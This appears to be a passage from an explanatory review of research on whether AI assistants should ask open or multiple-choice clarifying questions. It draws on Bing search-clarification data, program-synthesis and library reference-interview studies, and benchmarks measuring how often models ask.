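# Open and multiple-choice clarifying questions from AI assistants

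## What clarifying questions are and what forms they take

A clarifying question is a question that an AI assistant asks, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that take a request in ordinary language and return an answer or a finished piece of work. When a request leaves room for doubt, the assistant can guess, state an assumption and carry on, or ask. If it asks, the question needs a form. An open question lets the user answer in their own words. A multiple-choice question comes with a menu, a short list of answers to pick from. Survey researchers were arguing about this choice decades before anyone had an assistant to talk to. It has since become a practical matter for software, because assistants increasingly ask, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is That Clear?*

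### Why requests need clarifying

People leave things out when they speak. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists treat this as an ordinary feature of language. It does little harm between people who share a context, but an assistant often lacks that context. The user may also not yet know what they want or what it is called.

To study what people leave out of their questions, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of chat logs from three junior researchers using DR Tulu, an agent that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. The researchers reworded each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final wordings, the final wording added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a limit of scope (a period, a place, a population),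 37% lacked the right technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample is very small, and the logs cover only questions that failed at the first try. The percentages therefore describe what people omit when an omission matters, and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary request will need a clarifying question.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Removing all these details lowered the answers' scores for meeting the original need by 26% to 65%. For the two agents whose citations could be checked, the sources supported the claims about as well as before, so checking them would not show a reader that the agent had answered a different question.

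A wrong guess does more harm when an agent works through a long task alone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps on a table of calendar quarters for a user who meant fiscal quarters. On one set of tool-using tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three tries on 40% of tasks. That rose to 78% when the researchers supplied the goal a tenth of the way through, but supplying it 70% of the way through made no difference.

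An agent can fill some gaps in its information by looking things up, and it would be of little use if it stopped to ask about every one. *Trustworthy agents*, a text by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes other gaps as questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle".

### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it can be read in a few distinct ways. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version, each with a different actress.

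A request is underspecified when it reads well but leaves out a detail the result depends on. Wen and colleagues started with a question about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When they removed the mention of the tonsillectomy, the agent's answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

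*QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models can ask for a missing fact, formally distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. It treats a request as a constraint satisfaction problem, with a set of variables, rules that connect them, and one target variable to solve for. An ambiguous request can be translated into several such problems, while an underspecified request gives only one but lacks a value needed to solve for the target. For example, nobody can work out how many eggs a woman has left after using three without knowing how many she started with.

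Papers define underspecification differently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguous words and references as underspecification. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, limit the term to missing facts of the case and exclude doubts about intent. For assistants, a definition somewhere between these is more useful, in which a request is underspecified if it leaves out details that the result depends on. These details can include wishes the user hasn't formed yet.

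This distinction affects what kind of question an assistant can write. Huang and colleagues write that ambiguity "tends to declare itself", since the competing readings are in the request, and an assistant can copy them into a menu. An omission leaves no such sign in the request. Users may not know which details a task needs, as *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, notes about office work. A model can also fill the gap with an assumption without mentioning it. To write a menu for an underspecified request, the assistant has to notice the gap and then guess what might fill it.

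### "Make this report shorter"

A request can be both ambiguous and underspecified. Suppose a user uploads a document and types "make this report shorter". They could want the assistant to cut it to one page, add a summary at the top so that most readers can stop there, or remove the appendices. The request also doesn't say who will read the report or what must stay in it, and the user may never have considered either.

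*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the interpretations that a request permits from those that a particular model can come up with. The model can offer only the second group as options in a multiple-choice question. Some interpretations are also more likely than others, and assigning them probabilities makes it possible to calculate the value of a question.

Here is the same clarifying question in five forms:

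| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Open | What should the shorter version look like? |
| Open with illustrative examples | How should I shorten it? You might want, for example, a one-page version or a summary at the top. |
| Yes/no | Should I cut it to one page? |
| Menu | Should I cut it to one page, add a summary at the top, or remove the appendices? |
| Menu with a free-text option | Should I cut it to one page, add a summary at the top, remove the appendices, or do something else? (The last choice opens a text box.) |

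A yes/no question is the multiple-choice question with the fewest options. A "yes" confirms what the user meant, but a "no" rules out only one reading of the request. Models already ask both open and closed questions. In examples recorded by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked a closed question about whether to use fiscal or calendar figures for the first quarter, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an open one about what format the user would like.

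### Where open ends and closed begins

The second and fifth wordings are similar, although one is nominally open and the other is a menu. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) separates open from closed questions by their wording, so that a language model can apply the distinction automatically. Under its rule, a question is open if it allows answers beyond a fixed list. A question that contains "like", "such as", "for example" or "including" is open, even if it ends by asking which one the user means. So is a question that includes a catch-all such as "other" or "else", or one that offers no options. "Are you talking about A, B, or C?" is closed.

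By that rule, three of the five wordings above are open, including the menu with the text box. The yes/no question and the plain menu are closed, but adding "or something else" to the plain menu makes it open.

He and his colleagues at IBM Research adopted the rule so that they could score models' clarifying questions by counting the options. They built ClariEdge, a set of about 3,900 conversations, many with retrieved documents attached, and had models write clarifying questions for them. The user's last message needs clarifying in only some of the conversations. Precision is the share of the model's listed options that are valid. Recall, which measures coverage, is the share of the options in a reference question that the model's question also contains. For example, one user asks about "the language" that descended from Common Brittonic, and the reference question offers Welsh, Breton and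 Cornish. A model that offers Welsh, Cornish and Cumbric gets full precision, since Cumbric is a valid answer, but a recall of two thirds, since Breton is missing.

This doesn't work for a reference question like "Which park are you interested in?", which has no options to count. So the researchers added a token for openness and treated it as one more option. A model's question gets the token if it also allows other answers, so one that lists four parks "and others" qualifies.

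The rule is a bit awkward even in its own worked example. The Brittonic reference introduces its three languages with "such as", which should make it open, but the example scores it as a plain list of three. Wording also can't settle how people will take a question. Someone who reads the names of four restaurant chains after "like", and then "Which one are you referring to?", may well just pick a chain. Testing whether users have a list to choose from is closer to their experience, and by that test a menu with a text box is still a multiple-choice question.

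He and colleagues prescribed the format of the questions, so their results are little evidence of which formats models prefer. Their instructions called for a short description of each option when there were two or three, a bare list for four to eight, and an open question when there were more than eight or the context supplied none. They don't count how often each format came up, but they report how complete the lists were for the messages that each model rightly identified as ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol, working from instructions alone, had a precision of 93% but a recall of 73%, which fell to 64% where it had retrieved documents to draw on. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on ClariEdge had a recall of 86% overall and 91% with documents. So the options that a prompted model lists are mostly good, but it often leaves out others that are just as good. These omissions matter less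 when the question introduces its options with "such as", because the user can still name one that isn't listed.

*GuessingGame* (2025) provides a little evidence about which kinds of questions models ask when left to choose. Models had to identify something hidden by asking about it, and they seldom asked open questions unless the researchers forced them to. This is weak evidence about assistants, because most people would also use yes/no questions in that game.

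### How often assistants ask at all

Assistants often respond to ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, eight of the ten models identified between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models requested clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of them. Providing relevant Wikipedia passages mostly lowered the rate further. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, went from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suspect that training is the cause, because human raters reward responses that look helpful, and a direct answer looks more helpful than a question.

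Those rates cover all the ambiguous questions, including ones the model failed to recognise as ambiguous. Even if every request for clarification fell on a question the model had recognised, the highest rate would be only about 7%.

The evidence for the "knowing" half of the title is weaker. GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also gave that label to 62% of the clear ones, so some of its apparent success comes from using the label too often. The researchers had also asked for direct answers, which discourages clarifying questions, and the models were old by 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the newest).

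Later models ask more in some settings. When Wen and colleagues removed every kind of detail they could from a query, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked the user about it 13% to 18% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The other two agents asked 2% of the time or less. When Gulati and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning the user, GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all models asked fewer questions than ambiguous programming tasks required.

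Instructions can also make a model ask too often. In the IBM experiment, where the prompt told models to decide whether to ask, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 93% of the ambiguous messages, but also 52% of those that looked ambiguous but that the earlier conversation had already clarified. How often a model asks seems to depend on the set-up at least as much as on its ability to spot ambiguity.

There are three positions on how an assistant should ask a clarifying question: with a menu of options, with an open question, or with a combination of the two, which the question tools in some current products already offer. The dispute is about whether listed options change what people say they want, whether the list includes what the user means, how much the assistant learns from an answer relative to the effort it takes, and whether people check the result less after answering, as Zheng and colleagues found.

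## The case for offering a menu

An open question leaves most of the work to the user. Someone who wants a report shortened has to imagine the possible shorter versions, choose one and describe it. With a menu, they only have to read a few phrases and pick one.

Supporters of menus argue that people find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it, and that they often don't know the words a system uses. A menu can also show them a possibility they hadn't considered. Choosing an option is quick and leaves the assistant little to misread. If a user answers an open question with "just the main points", the assistant still doesn't know whether they want a one-page version or a summary at the top. It would know if they had chosen between those two options on a menu.

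### Recognition and vocabulary

Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing an item from memory, from recognition, which is judging whether a given item is the right one. Recognition is usually easier. Software designers applied this idea long ago, and most programs list their commands so that users don't have to remember them. The advantage should be largest for things hard to put into words. Siro and Abbasiantaeb (2025) give the examples of a style of dress and the symptoms of a skin condition, which people struggle to describe without reference pictures.

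The comparison with memory is limited because a participant in a memory test has seen the right item before. A user who has never thought about who will read the shorter report has no stored answer to recognise, and forms a preference while reading the options. The options may help the user decide, but they can also influence the answer, as survey researchers have found.

In a classic study, *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) examined the words people spontaneously use for things in five areas where computers were in use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Users at the time had to type the word the system expected, and simulations showed that a system that accepted only its designer's favourite word would fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations.

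Menus avoid this problem, because the user no longer has to guess the word. Furnas and colleagues proposed a different solution. In a passage of their introduction that Durusau quotes on a blog about indexing, they recommend long lists of aliases, so that the system accepts whatever word the user chooses, and report that such lists improved success rates by a factor of three to five. A language model has, in effect, learned a very long list of aliases, and can handle "trim", "condense" and "cut down" equally well. The old failure rates therefore can't be assumed to apply to assistants, and the proposed solution is arguably closer to an open question than to a menu.

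Some users still have no suitable word at all, like the researchers in Wen and colleagues' chat logs whose first questions lacked the right technical term. A menu can supply the term, provided that the user understands it. Rosenberg, who studied text-editor command names in the early 1980s, noted that people who see a name in a menu have to predict what it does from its ordinary English meaning. Their guesses reflected how similar the everyday word was to the system's action. An option labelled "executive abstract" will therefore help some users and puzzle others.

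### Spoken menus

The simplest menu is the question "Did you mean A or B?". *Guided Transformer* (Hashemi, Zamani and Croft, 2020) cites Coden and colleagues for studying this question as a way to tell apart things that share a name, but describes it as impractical for many open-ended searches. The paper also summarises a 2018 user study of voice search by Kiesel and colleagues, in which clarifying questions caused no dissatisfaction and sometimes increased satisfaction.

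*Query Clarification in Voice Search* (Bahrami, 2018), a master's thesis that Kiesel supervised, probably describes the same experiment. Fourteen people each carried out 13 tasks with a mock-up program for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. One task was to get the recipe for a B-52, which is both a cocktail and an aircraft. Depending on the version, the program answered directly, checked a single meaning with the user, or read out a menu. The menus contained three meanings, three categories, five meanings, or three meanings with longer explanations. Participants then rated the exchange, for example on how pleasant it was.

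Bahrami concluded that users don't mind being asked and that three options work best. The evidence for three options is thin, because the ratings that compare the menus come from five participants with intermediate English. None of the versions asked an open question, so the study can't show that users prefer menus to open questions. Menus also lose some of their advantage in speech, because listeners can't look back at the list. In one of Bahrami's slides, a user asks, "What was the first option?"

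### Clickable menus in Bing

Web search provided a much larger trial. By September 2019, Microsoft's search engine Bing was showing a "clarification pane" above the results of some searches, with a short question or heading and two to five answers to click. *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* (Zamani, Dumais and colleagues, 2020) describes how to write such questions and answers automatically. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports what people did with the pane across 74.6 million showings. Users could ignore the pane, since the ordinary results appeared just below it.

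The number of options made little difference. People clicked 5% less often than average on panes with two answers, 5% more often on panes with three, and 3% more often on panes with four or five. The researchers suspect that two answers don't always cover everything the search could mean. The wording of the question mattered far more, with click rates differing by as much as 500% between "Which … do you mean?" and "What are you trying to do?"

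The kind of search also mattered. People who typed a full question in ordinary language clicked 64% more often than others, which is encouraging for assistants, since that's how people write to them. Clicks were also about twice as common on "faceted" searches, which name a broad subject with several sides, as on ambiguous ones. This is a bit surprising, because menus are easiest to write for ambiguous searches. Zamani and colleagues explain it by noting that one meaning of an ambiguous search is often far more popular than the rest, and the top results already cover it.

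Some of the data fit the claim that menus show people possibilities they hadn't considered. In 7.3% of the interactions with the pane, users clicked more than one answer, apparently to explore. For the question "What version of Windows are you looking for?", Windows 10 got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. The researchers think these users had one version in mind all along and noticed only after searching that they hadn't specified it. If so, the benefit is slightly different, because the menu reminded them of a missing detail rather than giving them a new idea.

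When people used the pane, their searches showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall. Dissatisfaction meant leaving a result quickly or retyping a similar search within minutes. As the researchers warn, this isn't a fair test of the pane. Many searches never triggered it, and people who click on a helpful-looking answer differ from people who don't.

Clicks are also a less reliable signal of intent than the case for menus implies. Zamani and colleagues compared panes that were identical except that two neighbouring answers were swapped. In panes with two answers, the same answer got more clicks on the left than on the right in 56% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect. In panes with five answers, the effect of position mostly disappeared. Longer answers also got more clicks, wherever they appeared. These effects are small, and most clicks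 presumably do reflect what the user wanted.

*MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) describes three datasets in which Microsoft released part of this material. The largest pairs 414,362 searches with the pane that Bing showed for each. Only 71,188 of those panes, about 17%, received any clicks in a month. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so this isn't Bing's real click rate, but it suggests that people often ignore an optional menu. About 95% of the panes had the heading "select one to refine your search" and no question.

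### Clicks and ratings disagree

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined the hand-rated part of MIMICS with a later dataset, MIMICS-Duo, to study what makes a clarifying question satisfying. It concludes that specific questions satisfy users more than generic ones, that three to five options are better than two, and that short searches benefit most. The satisfaction scores came from human raters, who labelled each question good, fair or bad. The study did not measure whether searchers found what they were looking for.

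The Bing study also favoured specific questions, but the two papers disagree about which questions are specific. Zamani and colleagues call "What would you like to know about …?" generic, because it fits almost any search, and "What are you trying to do?" specific. Rahmani and colleagues treat the first as a request for detail and the second as only a request to rephrase. The table shows the clicks in MIMICS next to the ratings. The click level runs from 0 (no clicks) to 10 (the most-clicked tenth of the panes that got any clicks).

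| Question | Average click level | Rated good, MIMICS | Rated good, MIMICS-Duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you like to know about …? | 0.58 | 94% | 75% |
| Which … do you mean? | 0.61 | 100% | 50% |
| Which … are you looking for? | 1.73 | 68% | 83% |
| Who are you shopping for? | 1.96 | 57% | no data |
| What would you like to do with …? | 1.96 | 100% | 100% |
| What are you trying to do? | 3.38 | 0% | 100% |

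The question that people clicked on most got no good ratings in MIMICS, but all its ratings in MIMICS-Duo were good. The MIMICS result is based on only three panes, but clicks and ratings also diverged for longer searches, which got more clicks but lower ratings. Zamani and colleagues had already observed that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher quality.

In MIMICS, raters judged each question before they saw its options, so the number of options can't have affected their judgement. Yet they called 32% of questions with two options good, compared with 75% of those with three, 63% of those with four and 47% of those with five. The difference must come from something else, such as the kinds of searches that led to three options. When the raters then saw the options and judged them as a set, they gave the highest average score to sets of five. In MIMICS-Duo, the share of good ratings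 rises steadily from 65% with two options to 85% with five. Two options are probably often too few, but these data don't identify a best number.

### Choosing a behaviour or writing an example

Clicks and ratings can't show whether a menu helps people give the right answer, because that requires knowing what the right answer is. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied programs that computers write from examples, in a setting where the right answer was known.

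Suppose a user named Alice wants a program that blurs every face in her photos except her own, and she supplies one edited photo as an example. Many programs fit that photo. One blurs everyone who isn't Alice, another blurs everyone who isn't smiling, and a third blurs everyone who isn't blonde. The usual way to find the right one is an input–output query, where the system shows the user a new photo and the user marks what the program should do to it. Barnaby and colleagues built a tool called Socrates that asks a multiple-choice question instead. It describes an imaginary photo of Alice and two other people with different attributes, and asks which of them should stay unblurred.

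Socrates writes such a question in three steps. It looks for a situation in which many of the remaining programs would behave differently. It sorts the programs by what they would do there, and merges the groups until there are at most four, of roughly equal size. A language model then puts the situation and the options into plain English. Every candidate program belongs to exactly one option, so a pick eliminates all the programs in the other groups. The researchers define a question's disambiguation power as the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate:

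disambiguation power = 1 − (programs in the largest group ÷ all remaining programs)

With 100 programs in four groups of 25, any answer eliminates 75 programs, so the power is 0.75. If one group contains 70 programs, an answer might eliminate only 30, and the power falls to 0.3. Socrates balances this measure against a penalty for complexity, to avoid questions that are efficient but too complex to follow.

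To test how well people answer, the researchers recruited 18 computer science students with programming experience. Each student worked in three of four areas: reshaping tables, restructuring JSON files (a format for nested data), editing batches of images and searching images. In each area they did one task with Socrates and one with an older tool that asks input–output queries. They had two minutes to study a short written description of the goal and an example, and then answered all the tool's questions.

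| Area | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, input–output | Seconds per query, multiple choice | Seconds per query, input–output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The difference in accuracy is large for such a small study, and statistically significant (p = 0.00004). Lucky guesses can't account for it. Even if every question had offered only two options, and everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, 77% of the answers would still have come from people who knew. The time saving is less certain. It was statistically significant only for tables, where students otherwise had to type one out by hand. In the two image areas, the multiple-choice questions took slightly longer.

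Barnaby and colleagues also report that Socrates found the intended program in all 157 of their benchmark tasks, while the older tools found it in 76% to 86%. These tests used a simulated user who answered every question correctly. Real users make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended program. A typical task took about four questions. If users were as accurate as the students and their errors were independent, they would complete about 61% of such tasks without a mistake using multiple choice, compared with 17% using input–output queries.

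The study compared a menu with writing or marking an example output, not with an open question in plain language. Producing examples is laborious and leads to its own typical mistakes. One student miscounted the messages sent to an address while filling in a table. Another left out entries that should have appeared with an empty value, and others overlooked a half-hidden bicycle in the background of a photo. These students may have fully understood the goal. If asked in words what the program should do, they could have answered "count the messages each address sent and received", and a current language model would probably have interpreted it correctly. They could even have copied that sentence from the task description, so answering an open question in this study would have looked almost effortless.

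The students also always had a correct option to choose, because the right program was among the candidates. Users of assistants often don't, because an assistant that writes its own menu may leave out what the user means. The Bing panes often had this problem, and raters judged only 6.4% of them good overall, mostly because the raters could think of a meaning that was missing.

### Ease and accuracy

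A critic of menus can accept nearly all of this and still object that an easy answer isn't necessarily correct. People may pick an option quickly because it matches what they want or because it is convenient and good enough, and neither their click nor their satisfaction shows which. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions made people more satisfied, but people also accepted more faulty answers.

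In the Socrates study, easier questions did produce more correct answers. That is good evidence that choosing a described behaviour beats working out an example by hand, at least for technically trained people with a clear goal. Testing whether a menu beats an open question would take a different experiment, in which participants had a goal they hadn't received in words. For example, researchers could show them a finished short version of a report, take it away, and ask them to get the assistant to produce something like it. The same assistant would give some participants a menu and others an open question, and some menus would have to lack the right option, as some real menus do. Judges who didn't know which question each person had answered would then compare the results with the original. The researchers should also count time spent on corrections, since further editing can cancel out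 the time saved by a quick choice.

Even this would cover only users who already know what they want. Users who decide what they want while reading the menu have no earlier goal to compare the result with. Researchers could instead show these users the results of several answers, including some that weren't on the menu, and see whether they still prefer the result of the answer they picked.

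## The case for asking an open question

A multiple-choice question offers only the answers the assistant thought of. Suppose the assistant asks the user with the long report, "What should the shorter version look like?" The user replies that the finance director will read it on her phone before a two o'clock meeting and only wants to know whether the project is over budget. A list of options would not have included that answer. The assistant now knows to put the budget status in the first line, and it can decide whether to keep the appendices without asking another question.

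Supporters of open questions argue that whoever writes the options decides what the choice is about. An assistant that offers a one-page version, a summary and a version without appendices has assumed that length is the problem. Perhaps the problem is that the last reader found the report evasive, which the user can say in reply to an open question. Users can also give their reasons and say which matter most, which they can't do by clicking an option. An assistant that knows the reason for a request can decide many later details by itself. Survey researchers have long made a similar complaint about closed questions.

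The other argument for open questions is that people often ask for something other than what they need, a problem librarians faced long before AI assistants existed. An assistant that bases its multiple-choice options on such a request will offer several versions of the wrong thing.

### The reference interview

A "reference interview" is a conversation in which a librarian finds out what a visitor is looking for. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) bases its account of these conversations on taped 60-to-90-minute interviews with librarians and information specialists. It describes four levels of need, from a vague unease to the question the visitor finally asks. The examples in the table apply these levels to the long report.

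| Level | Taylor's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | An actual but unexpressed need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | A feeling that the report isn't working |
| Conscious need | An ambiguous, rambling description in the person's mind | "People lose interest. Maybe it's too long, or the point comes too late." |
| Formalized need | A clear statement of the question in concrete terms | "The board should find the budget request within a minute." |
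| Compromised need | The question as put to the system, recast to fit what it can deliver | "Make this report shorter." |

Visitors usually open with the compromised need. A skilled librarian works back to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one, before starting a search. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another visitor's request for an address from a directory turned into a search on moulds. Multiple-choice questions based on these first requests would have listed magazine issues or directories.

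Taylor lists five kinds of information that a librarian tries to get, and calls the visitor's motive probably the most critical. He observes that people who can't define what they want can often still explain why they need it. This suggests that some open questions are much easier to answer than others. For example, "What do you need it for?" is easier than "What should the shorter version look like?" because the user only has to describe their situation rather than design something.

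One exchange in the paper fits the case for open questions less well. A librarian recalls a man who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals used in plugs and jacks. He said no and mentioned binding posts. The librarian then suggested soldered terminals, and he said no, he meant the wrapped type. Both guesses were wrong, but the man's corrections brought the librarian closer to what he wanted. The librarian had worked in radio engineering, which helped in making sensible guesses. The man's freedom to say more than yes or no seems to have mattered more than the form of the question.

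All this is thin evidence. Taylor writes that nobody had quantitative data on such conversations, and the librarian reconstructed this one from memory. The four levels draw on earlier work by Taylor and by James Perry, so the interviews illustrate the levels more than they test them.

In *Neutral questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) proposed a technique librarians could learn. They treat looking for information as an attempt to make sense of a situation. A neutral question is an open question about that situation, what the person is stuck on, or how they hope to use the answer. It is neutral because the librarian doesn't assume which of the library's categories the need fits. In *Are We Getting Warmer?*, a handout on librarians' chats with users, Radford and Connaway (2007) quote Dervin and Dewdney's description of open questions as "invitations to talk" and give their own example, "How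 are you hoping to use this information?"

An open question can reveal a need that a multiple-choice question would miss. Suppose a visitor asks a librarian where the law books are. If the librarian asks "Criminal or civil?", the visitor will pick one, possibly the wrong one, and be directed to a shelf. Asking "What happened that made you want to look this up?" would reveal that the visitor's landlord has kept the deposit. The visitor needs a tenants' guide and the address of the small claims court, both of which would be hard to find among the law books.

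Some experimental evidence supports neutral questioning. In three public libraries in Ontario, users got more helpful answers from librarians trained in it than from untrained librarians or those trained in general counselling skills. Only 24 librarians took part, though, and users' ratings were already fairly high before the training. The training also covered more than the choice between open and closed questions, so the difference can't be attributed to question format alone.

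### Doctors and call centres

*The Structure of Patients' Presenting Concerns* (Heritage and Robinson, 2006) compared two ways doctors begin a visit. Some asked a general question, such as "What can I do for you today?", and others asked the patient to confirm a problem the doctor already knew about. Patients who heard a general question talked for longer and described more symptoms.

A doctor who asks for confirmation has usually read a note about the problem, and the patient may have just described it to a nurse. Some of the difference could come from what the patient had already said rather than from the question. Still, the result fits the worry about multiple-choice questions. A patient who has both sinus trouble and dizziness can truthfully answer yes to "Sinus trouble, is it?" and never mention the dizziness.

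*A Comparative Study of Speech in the Call Center* (Suhm et al., 2002) compared an open question with a menu in a field trial at a large telecommunications company. Some callers heard a touch-tone menu and pressed a key. Others described the reason for their call in their own words, and software routed their calls. More callers reached the right place with the open question, and callers preferred it.

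The company still had a fixed list of destinations, but with the open prompt, the software matched the problem to a category instead of the caller having to do it. Callers know that their bill looks wrong, but not whether the company files that under "billing" or "account changes". Current language models are far better at this matching than the software of 2002. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of open questions a little, because the menu was spoken, and three short options on a screen are much easier to use.

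### Tix's experiments with follow-up questions

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024) reports two experiments in which people requested a short document, such as a letter, and typed answers to three follow-up questions written by language models. The software then wrote one version from the request alone and another from the request and the answers. Participants compared the two without knowing which was which.

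The pilot used GPT-3.5 and had eight participants, and Tix observed most of their sessions. Across 14 sets of ratings, the two versions scored almost the same, but the comments were more informative. Participants liked questions that made them think about their needs in a new way. They saw no point in questions like "What is the name of your organization?", since they could fill in the name afterwards. Some also felt that the version based on their answers merely repeated what they had typed, while the other version sometimes contained a welcome new idea.

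Tix then told the models to write "insightful" questions and to keep some originality in the documents. In the full study, 65 people produced 71 pairs of documents online, each pair with a randomly chosen model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini). After judging the documents, participants could revise them with further instructions and judge them again, and they did so for 36 of the pairs.

| Judgement | Version with answers | Version without | No preference |
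|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 41 (58%) | 25 (35%) | 5 (7%) |
| More useful as it stood | 40 (56%) | 22 (31%) | 9 (13%) |
| Preferred overall, after revision | 18 (50%) | 13 (36%) | 5 (14%) |
| More useful, after revision | 13 (36%) | 12 (33%) | 11 (31%) |

Before revision, more people preferred the version with answers, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Tix reports 0.028 for overall preference and 0.016 for usefulness, using a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.07 and 0.04. After revision, the advantage shrinks and is no longer significant. Answering questions may save people a round of corrections more than it improves the final document.

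*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), a shorter account of the full study, reports as its key finding that users valued "open-ended, thought-provoking questions". The exit survey supports "thought-provoking", since three quarters of participants agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in ways they hadn't considered. About 60% disagreed that answering was annoying.

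The support for making questions "open-ended" is much weaker, because every question in both experiments came with a text box, even the unpopular one about the organisation's name. No participant saw the same question with options attached. Participants were contrasting questions that made them think with questions that collected a fact, and multiple-choice questions can do either. The experiments are decent evidence that asking a good question is better than asking none.

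The differences between models may be stronger evidence for open questions. GPT-3.5's questions got the highest ratings from their users for being thought-provoking, 8.0 out of 10 compared with 7.6 for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 users more strongly preferred the document based on their answers. Tix suspects that GPT-4 made better use of long answers that weren't neatly organised. If so, open questions become more valuable as models improve, and the best models of 2026 are far ahead of all three that Tix used.

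### Needs that the request doesn't mention

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao et al., 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks of clarifying questions cover only part of the problem because they assume a known subject area, a fixed set of details to fill in, or a small set of possible readings. In real conversations, users often haven't stated their goal or the details.

One of their examples is the request "Palo Alto Japanese food". The user wants a restaurant near University Avenue that suits a business meal, costs around $120 a head and preferably has a private room. An assistant could ask a multiple-choice question about the budget or the occasion. But a single question whose options were complete interpretations of the request would need an option for every combination of such preferences.

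The researchers tested whether models bring out such information using 4,930 detailed requests from the logs of a commercial assistant. They had language models label the goals and details in each request, then removed information in two stages. For example, they first removed the word "summarize" from a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, which hid the goal. They then removed most of the details too, leaving "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know what they removed, they can measure how much of it a model recovers.

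A language model plays the user. It knows the full request, but reveals a hidden item only when the assistant asks a question that matches it. The benchmark records how often a model asks instead of answering, and how efficiently it asks:

recovery rate = hidden items recovered ÷ number of turns spent asking

It also scores the final answer against the full request:

answer score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

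Precision falls when the answer relies on assumptions that the full request doesn't support, such as that the diner wants sushi. Recall falls when the answer leaves out something the user wanted, such as the private room. The score is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Model | Asks when the goal is vague | Asks when goal and details are vague | Answer score when goal and details are vague |
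|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.67 |

Untrained models almost always answered without asking anything first. Telling them to ask questions helped, but Qwen then also asked questions about 43% of the requests that were already complete. The trained version did so for only 5%.

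During training, a stronger model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and the simulated user answered them. The reward for each question counted the new items it brought out, plus an estimate of how good the final answer would be in the conversations that followed. Qwen then learned to favour questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point. Without that estimate, answer scores dropped by 0.06 to 0.07, which suggests that a question can be worth asking partly because of the questions it makes possible next.

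The skill carried over only partly to ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the trained Qwen asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1%. A Gemma model with the same training reached 34%.

These results show how much a request can leave out, but they provide little evidence about broad open questions because the simulated user is so literal. When the assistant asks, "any requirements for your meal?", the simulated user mentions only the occasion, though a real diner might well name the budget and the private room too. It gives both the city and the occasion if the assistant asks for them specifically, so the benchmark rewards targeted questions. Many of these can still be open, like "Which area would you like to dine in?", which the user answers in their own words. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated user cooperates more than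 real people do and has fixed preferences from the start.

### People who don't know what to say

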